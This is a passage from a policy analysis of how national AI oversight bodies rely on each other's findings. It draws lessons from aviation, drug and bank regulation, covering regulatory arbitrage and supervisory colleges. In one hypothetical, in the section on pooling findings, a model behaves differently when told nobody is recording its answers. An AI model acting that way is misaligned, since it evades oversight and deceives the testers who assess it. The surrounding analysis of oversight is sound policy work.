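Even one body with its own legal power to access a model could make a large difference. In the example at the start of this section, 10% of dangers went undetected because all ten bodies were refused access to the same models. If one of the bodies could still compel access to those models, and missed its usual 40% of the dangers in them, 4% of all dangers would go undetected.

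The example assumes that the company can comply. If the US bans the export of a model that the EU demands to inspect, the developer may have to defy one government or keep the model out of Europe. The dispute over UK AISI did not test which government would prevail, because Britain had no legal right to demand access. CEPS wants the AI Office to be able to test models' hacking skills itself instead of relying on developers' attestations. That would make the office's access more useful, but the office would still need to obtain the model.

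## When one authority relies on another

An oversight body that can't get access to a model can still accept the findings of one that can. Regulators call it reliance when one authority accepts another's finding instead of doing its own examination, and mutual recognition when two authorities agree to do this for each other. Bodies with full access may also rely on others to save work. If the White House had got its way in September 2026, British testers would have received American models only after American testers had finished with them, and would have had to decide how much of the testing to repeat.

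### What a clearance is worth

Suppose one model in ten has a certain fault, and Body A misses 40% of faults but raises no false alarms. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the fault. Body A finds 60 of these and clears the other 940 models, 40 of which are faulty. A model that Body A has cleared therefore has about a 4% chance of being faulty, down from 10%.

Body B must now decide how hard to test the 940 cleared models. If B detects faults as well as A and its misses are independent of A's, a full examination would find 24 more faults, or 2.6 per hundred models tested, compared with A's six per hundred for the same work. If their misses have the correlation of 0.375 used earlier, B would find only 15. A body short of staff could reasonably choose a lighter check.

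Suppose the lighter check misses 80% of the remaining faults. Body C sees two earlier clearances, so it checks even less and misses 90%. Body D sees three, so it only reads the paperwork and finds no faults.

| Body | Share of remaining faults it misses | Faulty models still undetected | Undetected if every body tested fully and independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40 | 40 |
| B | 80% | 32 | 16 |
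| C | 90% | 29 | 6 |
| D | 100% | 29 | 3 |

A minister who assumed that all four clearances came from full, independent examinations would put the chance of a fault at about 0.3%. The actual chance is about 3%, not much lower than after Body A's examination alone. If B, C and D had only read A's report, all 40 faulty models would have stayed hidden, as in the common-cause model.

The bodies in this example go wrong without being lazy or dishonest, because each knows the others' verdicts but not how they reached them. If Body C assumes that B tested fully, it will put the risk at 1.7% instead of the true 3.4%, and will cut its own testing too much. B could prevent that mistake by publishing how little it had tested, though few organisations like to disclose this.

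### Overlap and its critics

In 1969, the political scientist Martin Landau defended overlap between government agencies, which administrators usually regarded as waste. His paper, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, opens with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau thought that governments could also build a reliable whole from unreliable parts. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), he borrows the mathematician John von Neumann's result that the probability of failure falls exponentially as redundancy increases. The same multiplication makes ten independent oversight bodies look so reliable.

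Landau's other argument, which doesn't rely on multiplication, is that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts can't detect its own errors because it has nothing to compare its results with. Acquisition Talk, a blog about defence purchasing, gives rocket launches as an example. The Pentagon was paying over $400 million per launch on average, and could hardly know that this was too much until SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million.

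But Landau attached the condition that governments try competing strategies "both simultaneously and separately", according to the extract in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). Bodies that wait for each other's verdicts before deciding how hard to test meet neither part of that condition.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that this could reduce security in three ways:

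- Common-mode errors, another name for common-cause failures. Each extra guard might secretly work for the attackers, and one such insider could be enough to defeat the rest.
- Shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the job.
- Overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, compares this to drivers who speed up once they have seat belts.

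All three could affect AI oversight. The leaks discussed earlier resemble Sagan's insider problem, and a developer might release a riskier model because ten governments had looked at it. But shirking is closest to the example of the four bodies. Norman suspects it helps explain the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft in 2004. Its switches had apparently been installed upside down, and more than 100 reviewers missed the mistake. Norman thinks fewer reviewers would have had a better chance of catching it. That is a guess, since the same drawing may have misled them all.

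*Redundant Automation Monitoring* gives better evidence from an experiment in which participants watched an automated system for failures, either alone or with a partner. Those with a partner each found 25% fewer failures, and the pair together did no better than one person alone. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they did about as well as people working alone, and pairs found more failures than single monitors. Officials may shirk less than volunteers because they have careers at stake. But they seldom get this kind of feedback, since nobody learns of a danger that every oversight body has missed until it causes harm.

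Shirking wastes effort and, if it is strong enough, makes extra overseers harmful. Sagan's example starts with a guard who is 75% effective alone and assumes that each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that the result changes completely if each added guard instead removes 15%, or 5%, of every guard's remaining effectiveness. The table applies the three rules, assuming that one effective guard is enough and that guards succeed or fail independently.

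| Number of guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% per added guard | Each loses 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% |

Two guards are best and six are useless under Sagan's rule, but under the mildest rule more guards are always better within this range. Bunn found no public data that could show which rule is most accurate, and there are none for AI oversight either.

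Bunn also pointed out that having colleagues can make people more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. With more colleagues, they might have been willing to fight. Similarly, a small regulator with doubts about a powerful company's product may speak up only when others do.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built Sagan's three effects into a computer simulation. In the simulation, common-mode errors made extra guards backfire. Shirking led to wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse, while overcompensation caused no backfire by itself. But Ghaffarzadegan assumed that the capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed as their number grew, which makes infiltrators much more likely to get in.

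Guards at one site share an employer, but national oversight bodies answer to different governments and may want different things. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a government that chooses how many agencies to assign to a task. The agencies have their own aims and decide how hard to work. In the model, several agencies can help if none of them shares the government's aims. They help less if even one agency has roughly the same aims as the government, and may then achieve less than a single agency would, because each can leave the effort to another.

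This supports the earlier argument that having many bodies protects against the capture of one. It is less encouraging when all the bodies sincerely want to find dangers, because a body that cares only that somebody finds them may leave the work to another.

Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* reaches a similar result for several overseers of one agency. If an audit is expensive and the other overseers will learn its findings, each has a reason to wait for another to pay for it. Suppose an audit costs £3 million and its findings are worth £2 million to each of ten governments. The findings are worth £20 million in total, but no government would pay for the audit alone.

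### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities have long relied on one another. The authority in the country where an airliner is designed examines it first, and others largely build on that work, much as bank supervisors do with a foreign bank's home authority. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the first to examine Boeing's aircraft, and it certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in all. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

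The FAA then asked experts from nine other aviation authorities, along with NASA and some of its own staff, to review how it had certified the flight controls. The report of this Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes a chain of people who each depended on what the previous person had passed on.

The FAA itself relied on Boeing employees, who made many of the certification decisions on its behalf. During development, MCAS changed from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one, but Boeing didn't update all the certification documents to match. Boeing also didn't evaluate MCAS as one complete function in the documents it submitted. The FAA's engineers knew too little about the software to independently assess whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

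Information also went missing within the FAA. Around early 2016, a description of MCAS disappeared from the draft manual for flight crews. As a result, the FAA board that assessed pilot training did not fully know what the software did, and JATR concluded that the board would not have known its information was insufficient. Anyone who relies on another examiner runs this risk, because a document can look complete even when something has been left out.

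The European and Canadian authorities carried out their own reviews of the process Boeing used to prevent design errors in the MAX, rather than simply copying the FAA's verdict. But an authority that relied on the FAA's knowledge of MCAS could not have learned from it anything the FAA didn't know.

Reliance can also spread an assumption to countries where it doesn't hold. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react immediately to the kind of forces MCAS produced. JATR pointed out that this made no allowance for differences in training. Co-pilots at American airlines needed 1,500 hours of experience, while some other countries required only a commercial pilot's licence. An authority that accepted the American analysis therefore also accepted an assumption that might not fit its own pilots.

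After the first crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual, and the aircraft kept flying around the world. JATR noted that after a crash, other authorities depend on the country that designed the aircraft to act in their interest, although that country weighs risks according to its own rules and culture.

Other aviation regulators stopped relying on the FAA after the second 737 MAX crash. China grounded the aircraft the next day, 11 March. Britain and Australia then broke with convention by not following the FAA, as Fortune (2019) reported, and Europe's authority grounded the MAX across its region while the FAA repeated that it saw no safety issue. Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, at first refused to ground the planes and said he wouldn't hesitate to fly on one. Travelweek's *Boeing and the worldwide grounding of the 737 Max* reports that he changed his mind on 13 March,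 citing new data. *Last to ground the Max a Year Ago, FAA's global status shaken* (Levin, Ryan and Philip, 2020) reports that the FAA grounded the aircraft the same day and was the last authority to do so.

Having separate national authorities clearly led to faster action, but not to better detection. None of them had found the fault in time to prevent the crashes. Afterwards, they all knew that two aircraft of the same new type had crashed within five months, but they differed in how much more evidence they needed before acting. The faster action gave much of the world two more days of safer flying. A second, independent review of MCAS before 2017 might have prevented both crashes.

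Authorities can follow one another towards caution as well as complacency. The groundings were not independent of each other either. Fortune described the later ones as helping to legitimise China's decision, so the number of countries that grounded the MAX is weak evidence of how many had reached that conclusion by themselves. As with Bunn's guards, defying the FAA was probably easier when others were doing it too.

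Christopher Hart, who chaired the review, gave a reason why the FAA should not have decided alone. *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee* (Hart, 2019) contrasts the MAX with the only two other airliners the FAA had grounded in 40 years, the DC-10 in 1979 and the Boeing 787 in 2013. Their faults were purely mechanical, so the country that built them could judge them for everyone. The danger of an MCAS failure depended partly on whether the pilots knew how to handle it. A Lion Air crew had coped with one on the same aircraft that crashed the next day. Each country that trains pilots therefore had its own pilots' readiness to assess.

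Hart's distinction is useful for AI. A model's ability to write working malware doesn't depend much on which country tests it, so one oversight body can reasonably rely on another's finding. But a clearance from London or Washington may not show whether the model's safeguards hold in Korean, or whether Kenya's hospitals could withstand the malware.

### A drug refused and warnings that differ

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to follow other countries' authorities on thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness. The drug went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and then in dozens of other countries. When an American company applied to sell it in 1960, it had an apparently good record going back several years. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, found the company's evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, including proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy.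 She was still waiting in November 1961, when the German manufacturer withdrew the drug because of evidence that it caused severe malformations. About 10,000 affected children were born worldwide. The United States had few cases, most of them caused by samples that the company had given to doctors.

If Kelsey had treated foreign sales as a clearance, the American toll would have been far higher. But the case doesn't cleanly test many examiners against one. West Germany and Britain did not then require a government authority to approve a drug's safety before sale, so sales there didn't mean that an authority had examined thalidomide. Canada did review new drugs, and it allowed thalidomide. Kelsey held the drug back because she demanded stronger evidence than others did, not because she had discovered that it caused malformations. Demanding stronger evidence also delays harmless drugs.

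Better detection is also hard to tell from a stricter standard in a much larger body of evidence. *Comparative Analysis of Medicines Safety Advisories* (Perry, Bhasale and colleagues, 2019) compared the warnings that regulators in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States issued about medicines already on sale. It examined 1,441 advisories over ten years, covering 680 safety concerns. The four regulators decided consistently whether to warn the public only 10% of the time, according to the University of British Columbia, where some of the researchers worked.

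This could mean that the regulators notice different dangers. If so, it strengthens the case for having many bodies, because each regulator catches many dangers that the others miss. The Australian figures seem at first to fit this explanation. Australia's regulator issued advisories on only 183 of 619 relevant risks, according to The Medical Republic's *Is the TGA failing to report drug risks?*. At least one of the other three regulators had warned about each of the remaining 436.

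The regulators may instead know about much the same dangers but set different thresholds for warning the public. Gerald Dal Pan of the FDA made a similar argument in a reply to the study. According to RAPS (2019), a society for people who work in drug regulation, he said that each regulator has its own criteria for advisories and that the main way to announce a new risk is to change a medicine's label. He added that regulators share safety information to understand one another's decisions, not to reach the same ones. Dal Pan was defending his own agency, but if regulators routinely tell each other about risks, the lack of an advisory from one of them is weak evidence that it missed the danger.

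A later comparison gives the second reading some support. The supplementary data for *Safety warnings on the same harmful effects of medicines* cover 40 harms that the same four regulators had all warned about. In 14 of these cases, some regulators mentioned deaths and others didn't. Regulators can therefore know about the same harm and still tell the public different things, but the comparison can't show how many of the 680 earlier disagreements arose that way.

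Perry and colleagues' data also leave out the harms that matter most here, those that all four regulators missed. The 680 concerns they compared include only those on which at least one regulator had issued an advisory. Low agreement on published warnings is therefore compatible with the regulators missing many of the same harms. To separate the two readings, researchers would need internal records showing when each regulator first learned of a risk and what it decided to do.

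### The case for reliance

Few authorities could examine everything for themselves, though these cases might suggest that they should. JATR found that even the FAA had very few experts on how people interact with aircraft systems, and that some of the engineers overseeing Boeing had limited experience of key technical aspects of the MAX. Hart told the Senate that aviation regulators worldwide find it increasingly difficult to hire and keep leading technologists. He was explaining why they delegate work to manufacturers, but the shortage is a stronger reason to rely on another authority, which isn't selling the product. AI oversight bodies compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world.

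If each body insists on examining models itself, many models may not be examined at all. Suppose ten bodies can each examine one model a month, ten new models appear every month, and each body misses 40% of faults. If all ten examine the most famous model, they will find nearly every fault in it and none in the other nine, which is about 10% of the faults in all ten models. If they each examine a different model and rely on each other for the rest, they will find 60%.

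Relying on another body's test also lets a body look for a different fault. In the example at the start of this section, Body B could repeat A's test on the 940 cleared models and find at most 24 more faults. If it instead tested those models for an equally common fault that A had not looked for, it would find about 56. However, only one body would then be testing for each fault. A group of bodies might accept that for moderate dangers but not for the worst ones.

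Small states gain the most, because a country with no testers of its own can learn of a danger on the day another country announces it. In Perry and colleagues' data, a doctor in Australia could have found hundreds of extra warnings by reading what other regulators had published.

Relying on another body's alarm is safer than relying on its clearance. Suppose Body A still misses 40% of faults but also raises false alarms on 5% of sound models. Its alarm raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 57%, while its clearance lowers that chance only to about 4.5%. A small country can therefore act on a foreign alarm immediately, even if only by pausing the model's use in its hospitals until someone has checked it. The country has much less reason to treat a foreign clearance as conclusive, particularly if it can't tell whether the issuing body tested the model or read somebody else's report.

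## When developers can choose their overseer

A clearance is even weaker evidence of safety if the developer chose the body that issued it. Suppose three bodies work independently and have a 70%, 50% and 20% chance of detecting a certain fault. If all three must examine the model, at least one finds the fault 88% of the time, because all three miss it 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8). If each body accepts the others' clearances, a developer who wants an easy examination will choose the third, and the chance of detection falls to 20%.

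Adding bodies can then make a fault less likely to be detected. The table shows the effect of adding a fourth body that would detect the fault only 10% of the time.

| Rule | Detection with three bodies | Detection with four bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Every body examines the model | 88% | 89% |
| A lottery picks one body | 47% | 38% |
| The developer picks one body | 20% | 10% |

These figures for the developer's choice are the worst case. Developers may not know which body is weakest, and one with a sound model might prefer the strictest, because its clearance would impress customers. But if sound models go elsewhere, the weak body's clearances become even less informative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are faulty, and their developers often suspect a problem, so they take 90 of them to the weakest of the three bodies. Half of the sound models go there too. The body finds 18 faults and clears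 522 models, of which 72 are faulty. That is 14%, compared with 10% of all models before testing, so a minister who knew how developers chose should worry more about a model after this clearance than before it.

Economists call it regulatory arbitrage when a firm arranges to fall under the most lenient overseer. AI oversight is too new to show how common this is, but American banks have been able to choose between state and national supervisors since 1863.

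### One bank, two examiners

An American bank gets its charter, or licence to operate, from either the national government or a state. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. A state bank has two supervisors: its state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). All of these supervisors rate banks from 1 (no concern) to 5 (needs immediate attention). A bad rating raises a bank's insurance premiums and brings more frequent examinations.

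If state supervisors give better ratings, they may be lenient, or healthier banks may have chosen them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) separates these explanations using a 1994 law under which state and federal examiners alternated at the healthier state banks every 12 or 18 months. The schedule determined who examined a bank, regardless of its preference or condition. This allows a comparison of the same bank's ratings under state and federal examiners. If the ratings tended to worsen when federal examiners came and improve when state examiners returned, the change of examiner had to be the cause.

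Between 1996 and 2010, moving from a state examiner to a federal one worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the amount it typically varied over time (its standard deviation). Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades but 45% of the upgrades. Federal and state ratings differed most on the quality of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. Some banks also seemed to tidy their books in the six months before a federal examination, so the true gap may have been larger.

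The state examiners don't seem to have been corrupt, since states whose examiners more often went on to jobs in finance were, if anything, less lenient. Examiners were more lenient in states that spent less on training and when the local economy was weak. A national AI body could have similar reasons to go easy on a company that employs thousands of people in its country.

The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), objected to an early draft of the study, arguing that state and federal examiners confer throughout, so their examinations are not independent, and that a harsher rating isn't necessarily the correct one. The first point, if anything, makes the gap between their ratings more striking, since examiners who confer should give similar ratings. The second objection is stronger. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks with a wider gap between their federal and state ratings were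 more likely to become "problem banks" later. But a problem bank is by definition one that examiners have rated 4 or 5, so this partly compares ratings with other ratings. States with wider gaps also had more bank failures, which is more convincing evidence, although the researchers caution that this doesn't prove leniency caused the failures.

Their most useful result for AI oversight concerns the start of the rotation. Until then, state and federal supervisors both oversaw these banks in every period. Afterwards, they took turns examining the banks, and each accepted the other's results. The state banks then received more favourable ratings and reported fewer bad loans, compared with similar national banks and savings institutions whose supervision hadn't changed. The change also reduced their costs, as intended.

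### Banks that changed supervisor

The rotation study shows that supervisors differ, but not that banks exploit the difference, because the banks could not choose who examined them next. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, studied banks that did choose, changing supervisors by switching between a national and a state charter. Among national banks rated 3, about a third of those that stayed got a better rating at their next examination, compared with roughly two thirds of those that switched. For state banks, the figures were about one third and about one half.

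Banks that switched may have received better ratings because they were healthier, since supervisors are supposed to turn away unsound banks. To separate the effect of switching from that of health, Rezende used the fees that supervisors charge. These depend largely on a bank's size, rise unevenly with size and change over time, so they can give a bank a reason to switch that is unrelated to its health. Rezende calculated what each bank would have paid if only its size mattered, and used those fees to isolate the effect of switching. Switching still improved ratings, raising a bank's chance of getting a 1 or 2 to almost 100%.

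Ratings improved whichever way banks switched between supervisors, which is hard to explain if one supervisor is simply stricter than the other. Rezende considers the result consistent with supervisors competing for banks by rating newcomers generously. If that explanation is right, the fixed detection rates in the three-body example are too optimistic, because a body that wants a developer's business may search for dangers less thoroughly than it could.

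Supervisors have a motive to keep the firms they oversee. Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, reports that the OCC lost fees worth 2% of its budget when Chase Manhattan took a state charter in 1995. When Chase's successor returned to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue. An AI oversight body that tests models with developers' consent may not depend on fees, but it depends on developers for access to their next model.

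Colonial Bank changed supervisors three times. It joined the Federal Reserve System in 1997, took a national charter in 2003 and returned to a state charter in 2008, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) was preparing to downgrade it. The bank failed the following year. According to Rezende, the OCC believed that its examiners' findings had prompted the 2008 switch.

Yet Rosen found little harm in switching overall. American banks changed their main federal supervisor 2,298 times between 1977 and 2003, and about a third of these changes followed mergers. Among banks that had not recently merged, Rosen found that profitability generally stayed level or rose after a switch, and the risk of failure did not increase. An earlier paper, *Is Three a Crowd?* (Rosen, 2003), found signs that supervisors specialise, and that switching helps banks escape examiners who want a quiet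 life. The Richmond Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, reports that most switches since the financial crisis have been by small banks moving to state charters. A law professor it quotes says these banks like having a supervisor who answers the phone.

Rosen and Rezende can both be right. Rezende found that banks that had switched overseers failed more often than other banks with the same rating. If a switch improves a bank's rating from 3 to 2 without changing its risk, the bank will be more likely to fail than others rated 2, but no more likely than it was before. The better rating harms the public only if somebody relies on it. People are meant to rely on an AI body's clearance, so Rezende's result is the more worrying one here.

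Rosen's data also end before the crisis of 2007. The official inquiry into the crisis concluded that some institutions had switched supervisors to seek lenient treatment. In 2010 Congress abolished one federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, and made switching harder.

### Banks that went abroad

National AI bodies are more separate from each other than two American agencies are, so evidence on banks that operate across borders may be a better guide. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tracked lending and investment by banks from 26 countries in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. These grew faster where rules were lighter. All else equal, growth was 2.25 percentage points a year higher in the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities than in the country with the most, a large difference given the average growth rate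 of 2.9%. Money also tended to flow to countries with weaker supervisors.

But lax rules attracted much more money to developed countries with strong protection for property and creditors than to others. Houston and colleagues also acknowledge that the flows could instead have led governments to change their rules.

A study of 916 cross-border bank takeovers is more reassuring. Taboada (2015) describes this work, done with Andrew Karolyi, in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*. Buyers tended to come from countries with strict rules, as arbitrage would predict, but they did not necessarily choose targets in the countries with the weakest rules. The target's share price rose more when the buyer came from a stricter country. One explanation is that the buyer brings sound supervision with it. However, share prices reflect what investors expect to gain, and a deal can benefit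 them while leaving taxpayers with more of the risk.

### What AI developers have done

The clearest cases in AI are products that reached strict markets late or not at all. Google opened its chatbot Bard to most of the world in May 2023, but not to the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection authority had asked for more information. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-interpreting Llama model in the EU because European rules were too unpredictable. Both disputes were mainly about privacy, not dangerous capabilities. The 2026 dispute over British access to American models differed because the request to hold models back reportedly came from the White House.

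Withholding a product from a strict country protects people there from its faults, but other countries lose the benefit of the strict body's examination. In the three-body example, if the developer avoids the country with the 70% body and the other two both test the model, detection falls from 88% to 60%. A delay can still be a good sign that the strict authority had some effect, as when Google added privacy controls before launching Bard in Europe.

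Developers also use models inside the company before releasing them. METR's access to unreleased models at four companies in early 2026 confirms this, but doesn't show that anyone does it to avoid oversight. Developers would do it anyway, but stricter checks on release could give them a reason to keep their most capable models internal for longer. The EU's AI Act covers systems that companies sell or put into service in the EU, so it doesn't cover a model that engineers use only in a Californian office, unless the company means to offer it in Europe later.

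### Open weights and the choice of sandbox

Developers can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download and run it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a Stanford count in which 65.7% of the large general-purpose models released in 2023 were open, up from 44.4% the year before. Open release can create the weakest-overseer problem even if governments never agree to accept each other's clearances. Once a developer has published weights from a lenient country, people in strict countries can download them too, and no overseer can recall the copies. Meta's licence denied European companies the rights to its image-reading Llama models, but a licence can't stop a determined user from running them. Most developers have ordinary reasons to publish weights, such as attracting users and outside researchers, and it is still only a prediction that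 developers will choose a country for its lenient overseer.

Another predicted form of arbitrage involves regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision and gets advice on complying with the law. The AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes, and the version adopted in 2024 gave them until 2 August 2026. The sandboxes are mainly for high-risk applications, such as software that screens job applicants, and less for the general-purpose models that most national AI bodies test. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that companies may shop around for the most convenient sandbox if national regulators interpret the Act differently. Governments have a reason to compete, because a popular sandbox could attract AI businesses.

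A company gains less from choosing a lenient sandbox than it might seem. According to Ahern, a sandbox can't relax the law for the companies in it, and a company that leaves one gets no presumption that its product complies. Other authorities are supposed to look favourably on the sandbox's final report, but they don't have to accept it as clearance. Ahern also suspects that companies may find sandboxes unattractive, partly because they worry about confidentiality. Low uptake may therefore be a more immediate risk than companies seeking out lenient sandboxes.

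### Why moving is hard

An American bank can change its supervisor by changing its charter, but an AI developer can't escape the EU's AI Act by moving its headquarters from Paris to Dubai, because the law applies to what it sells in the EU. Avoiding the law would mean giving up a market of about 450 million people. A developer that stays in that market may also find it cheaper to sell one version everywhere than to maintain a less safe one for lenient countries.

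This kind of law limits the harm from letting developers choose their overseer. If the 70% body examines every model sold in its country, regardless of earlier clearance, detection in the example rises from 20% to 76%, even if the developer still picks the weakest body for everywhere else. A country with a large market can therefore protect others by requiring its own examination, provided that it shares its findings and the developer keeps selling there.

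The leading developers are also concentrated in two countries, the United States and China. They depend on staff, investors and computing power that would be hard to assemble elsewhere. Abiri reports that private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. A small country with permissive rules would struggle to offer even the lower figure. This fits Houston and colleagues' finding that banks wanted good institutions as well as light regulation. But if both governments are lenient, their developers don't need to go abroad to find a lenient overseer.

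### Overseers that compete for developers

In 2019 the AI policy researcher Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a regulatory market, in which developers would choose their regulator. A government would set the outcomes it wants, license private regulators to achieve them, and require each developer to hire one. The government could withdraw the licence of any regulator that fell short.

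Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary system of private oversight bodies. Developers that join one and meet its standard of care would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that several bodies should try different standards and ways of checking compliance because nobody yet knows which approach is best. The bodies would oversee companies rather than individual models, which could extend oversight to models used only inside a company.

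Letting developers choose their overseer has advantages. A developer could leave a body that was slow or incompetent, much as the banks Rosen studied escaped examiners who wanted to avoid effort. Governments could also compare several methods at once and learn which ones work. But each model might still get only one examination, so this variety would help less with any particular model than having several bodies test it.

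A licence could at least exclude the weakest bodies. If the government refused to license any body that detected less than half of all faults, the developer in the three-body example could pick none weaker than the 50% body. Detection would be far better than 20%, though still well short of 88%. One examination would also cost much less than three, which may be a sensible trade-off for a moderate danger.

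It is hard to tell which bodies deserve a licence. Suppose a good body and a bad one each clear 20 models a year, and 1% of the models cleared by the good body later cause a serious accident, compared with 2% for the bad one. After five years, the government should expect one accident from the good body and two from the bad one, a difference that could easily be chance. A government that polices outcomes would have to directly test how well the bodies find faults, because waiting for accidents would take too long.

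Ball says the proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and they would have to be strong. The developers whose models customers are most likely to misuse have the most to gain from both protection from lawsuits and a lenient body. If such a body cleared a dangerous model, people harmed by the model would lose one way to hold the developer to account.

### Warnings that developers will leave

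Companies can easily warn that they might leave a country, and governments can't easily tell whether they are serious. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and it stayed. In 2025 Anthropic told the US government that a shortage of energy might force American developers to relocate overseas. Abiri quotes this warning alongside the industry's requests for lighter rules, but because it was about energy, it is poor evidence that safety testing drives developers away.

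Abiri mainly argues against a related claim, that a country must drop safety rules to win the AI race. That claim holds only if deregulation speeds up development considerably, the resulting lead lasts, and being first brings more security than hurried development takes away. Abiri disputes all three conditions. On one popular ranking of chatbots, for example, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, despite far greater American investment. Abiri also argues that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty.

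The shrinking lead is good evidence against sacrificing safety for a permanent advantage, but it doesn't settle whether developers would move to countries with more lenient rules. It even gives some support to worries about regulatory arbitrage, because if capabilities spread within months, a dangerous model that a strict country keeps off the market may soon have an equivalent in a lenient one. The banking evidence is more useful for predicting whether developers would move. It suggests that lenient rules attract business, though much less to countries with little else to offer.

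Warnings that developers will leave can still weaken oversight if governments believe them. China's 2023 draft rules for generative AI would have required blanket licensing before release. The final rules dropped this requirement but kept security assessments, and Abiri cites scholars who think competition with other countries influenced the change. In the three-body example, suppose the governments with the two stronger bodies feared losing developers and relaxed their testing until those bodies were no better than the weakest. Detection would fall from 88% to 49%, even if no developer had moved and every body still examined every model.

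## Supervisory colleges and the pooling of findings

Even if every body examines every model strictly, a danger can go unnoticed because no single body has enough evidence to act. Suppose testers in London find that a model does surprisingly badly on one hacking test, testers in Seoul find that it behaves differently when told nobody is recording its answers, and officials in Brussels receive a company's report of a minor incident involving it. Suppose also that one model in twenty is dangerous, and that each sign appears with half of all dangerous models and a tenth of harmless ones, independently of the others. Governments act only when they are at least 40% sure that a model is dangerous.

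One sign raises the chance of danger from 5% to 21%, which is too low for a body to act on, so three bodies that keep their findings to themselves never act. If they pool their findings, two signs are enough, because the chance of danger is then 42% even if the third body found nothing. With three signs, it is 87%. By pooling, the bodies catch half of all dangerous models and wrongly act on about 3% of harmless ones.

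They could instead act on any single sign of danger. They would then catch 88% of the dangerous models, but they would also act on 27% of the harmless ones, which governments and developers would probably not tolerate for long.

Pooling helps this much only if the signs come from separate sources. Three bodies that had all read the same incident report would share a single sign, much as several governments had only Curveball's word.

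### How a bank's college works

Bank supervisors have faced this problem for decades, because no national authority can easily see all of an international bank. Their main answer is the supervisory college, a standing group of the authorities that supervise one cross-border bank. If a bank has its headquarters in Paris and subsidiaries in Warsaw and Prague, the home supervisor is responsible for the group as a whole. The Polish and Czech authorities are host supervisors, each responsible for the subsidiary in its own country.

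The home supervisor runs the college. Under guidance from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, it decides who joins, sets the agenda, circulates papers and records what the members agree to do (*Principles for effective supervisory colleges*, 2014). It should invite host supervisors from countries where the bank has a large share of the local market, as well as from those that matter most to the bank's balance sheet. The core members of the largest banks' colleges should meet in person at least once a year and keep in touch between meetings.

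Members are supposed to share their risk assessments, important findings, stress-test results, plans for future examinations and any action they have taken against the bank. But the Basel Committee warns that the more members a college has, the less they may effectively share. Many colleges therefore have a small core that exchanges detailed information and a wider group that receives less of it. This protects confidential information, but a host supervisor outside the core may hold information that the core lacks without knowing that anyone needs it.

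Most colleges don't make decisions. Each supervisor keeps its own legal duties even when the work is shared. In the EU, however, the supervisors of a banking group must try to agree on how much capital the group and its subsidiaries need, and on any serious problems with the group's access to cash. They have four months from the day the home supervisor submits its report on the group's risks.

If the supervisors in a college disagree, any of them can refer the dispute to the European Banking Authority (EBA) before the four-month deadline, and the EBA decides within a month. If none of them does, the home supervisor decides for the group, and each host supervisor decides for the subsidiary in its own country. A worried host can then demand more capital locally without persuading everyone else, which avoids the main weakness of a unanimity rule.

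### Information shared but not combined

The EBA also checks how well colleges work, and its *Supervisory Convergence* (2026) describes six that its staff followed closely in 2025. Cooperation was good overall, and members generally exchanged information, including early warning signs such as worsening loans. Most of the six also let members question the bank's representatives directly.

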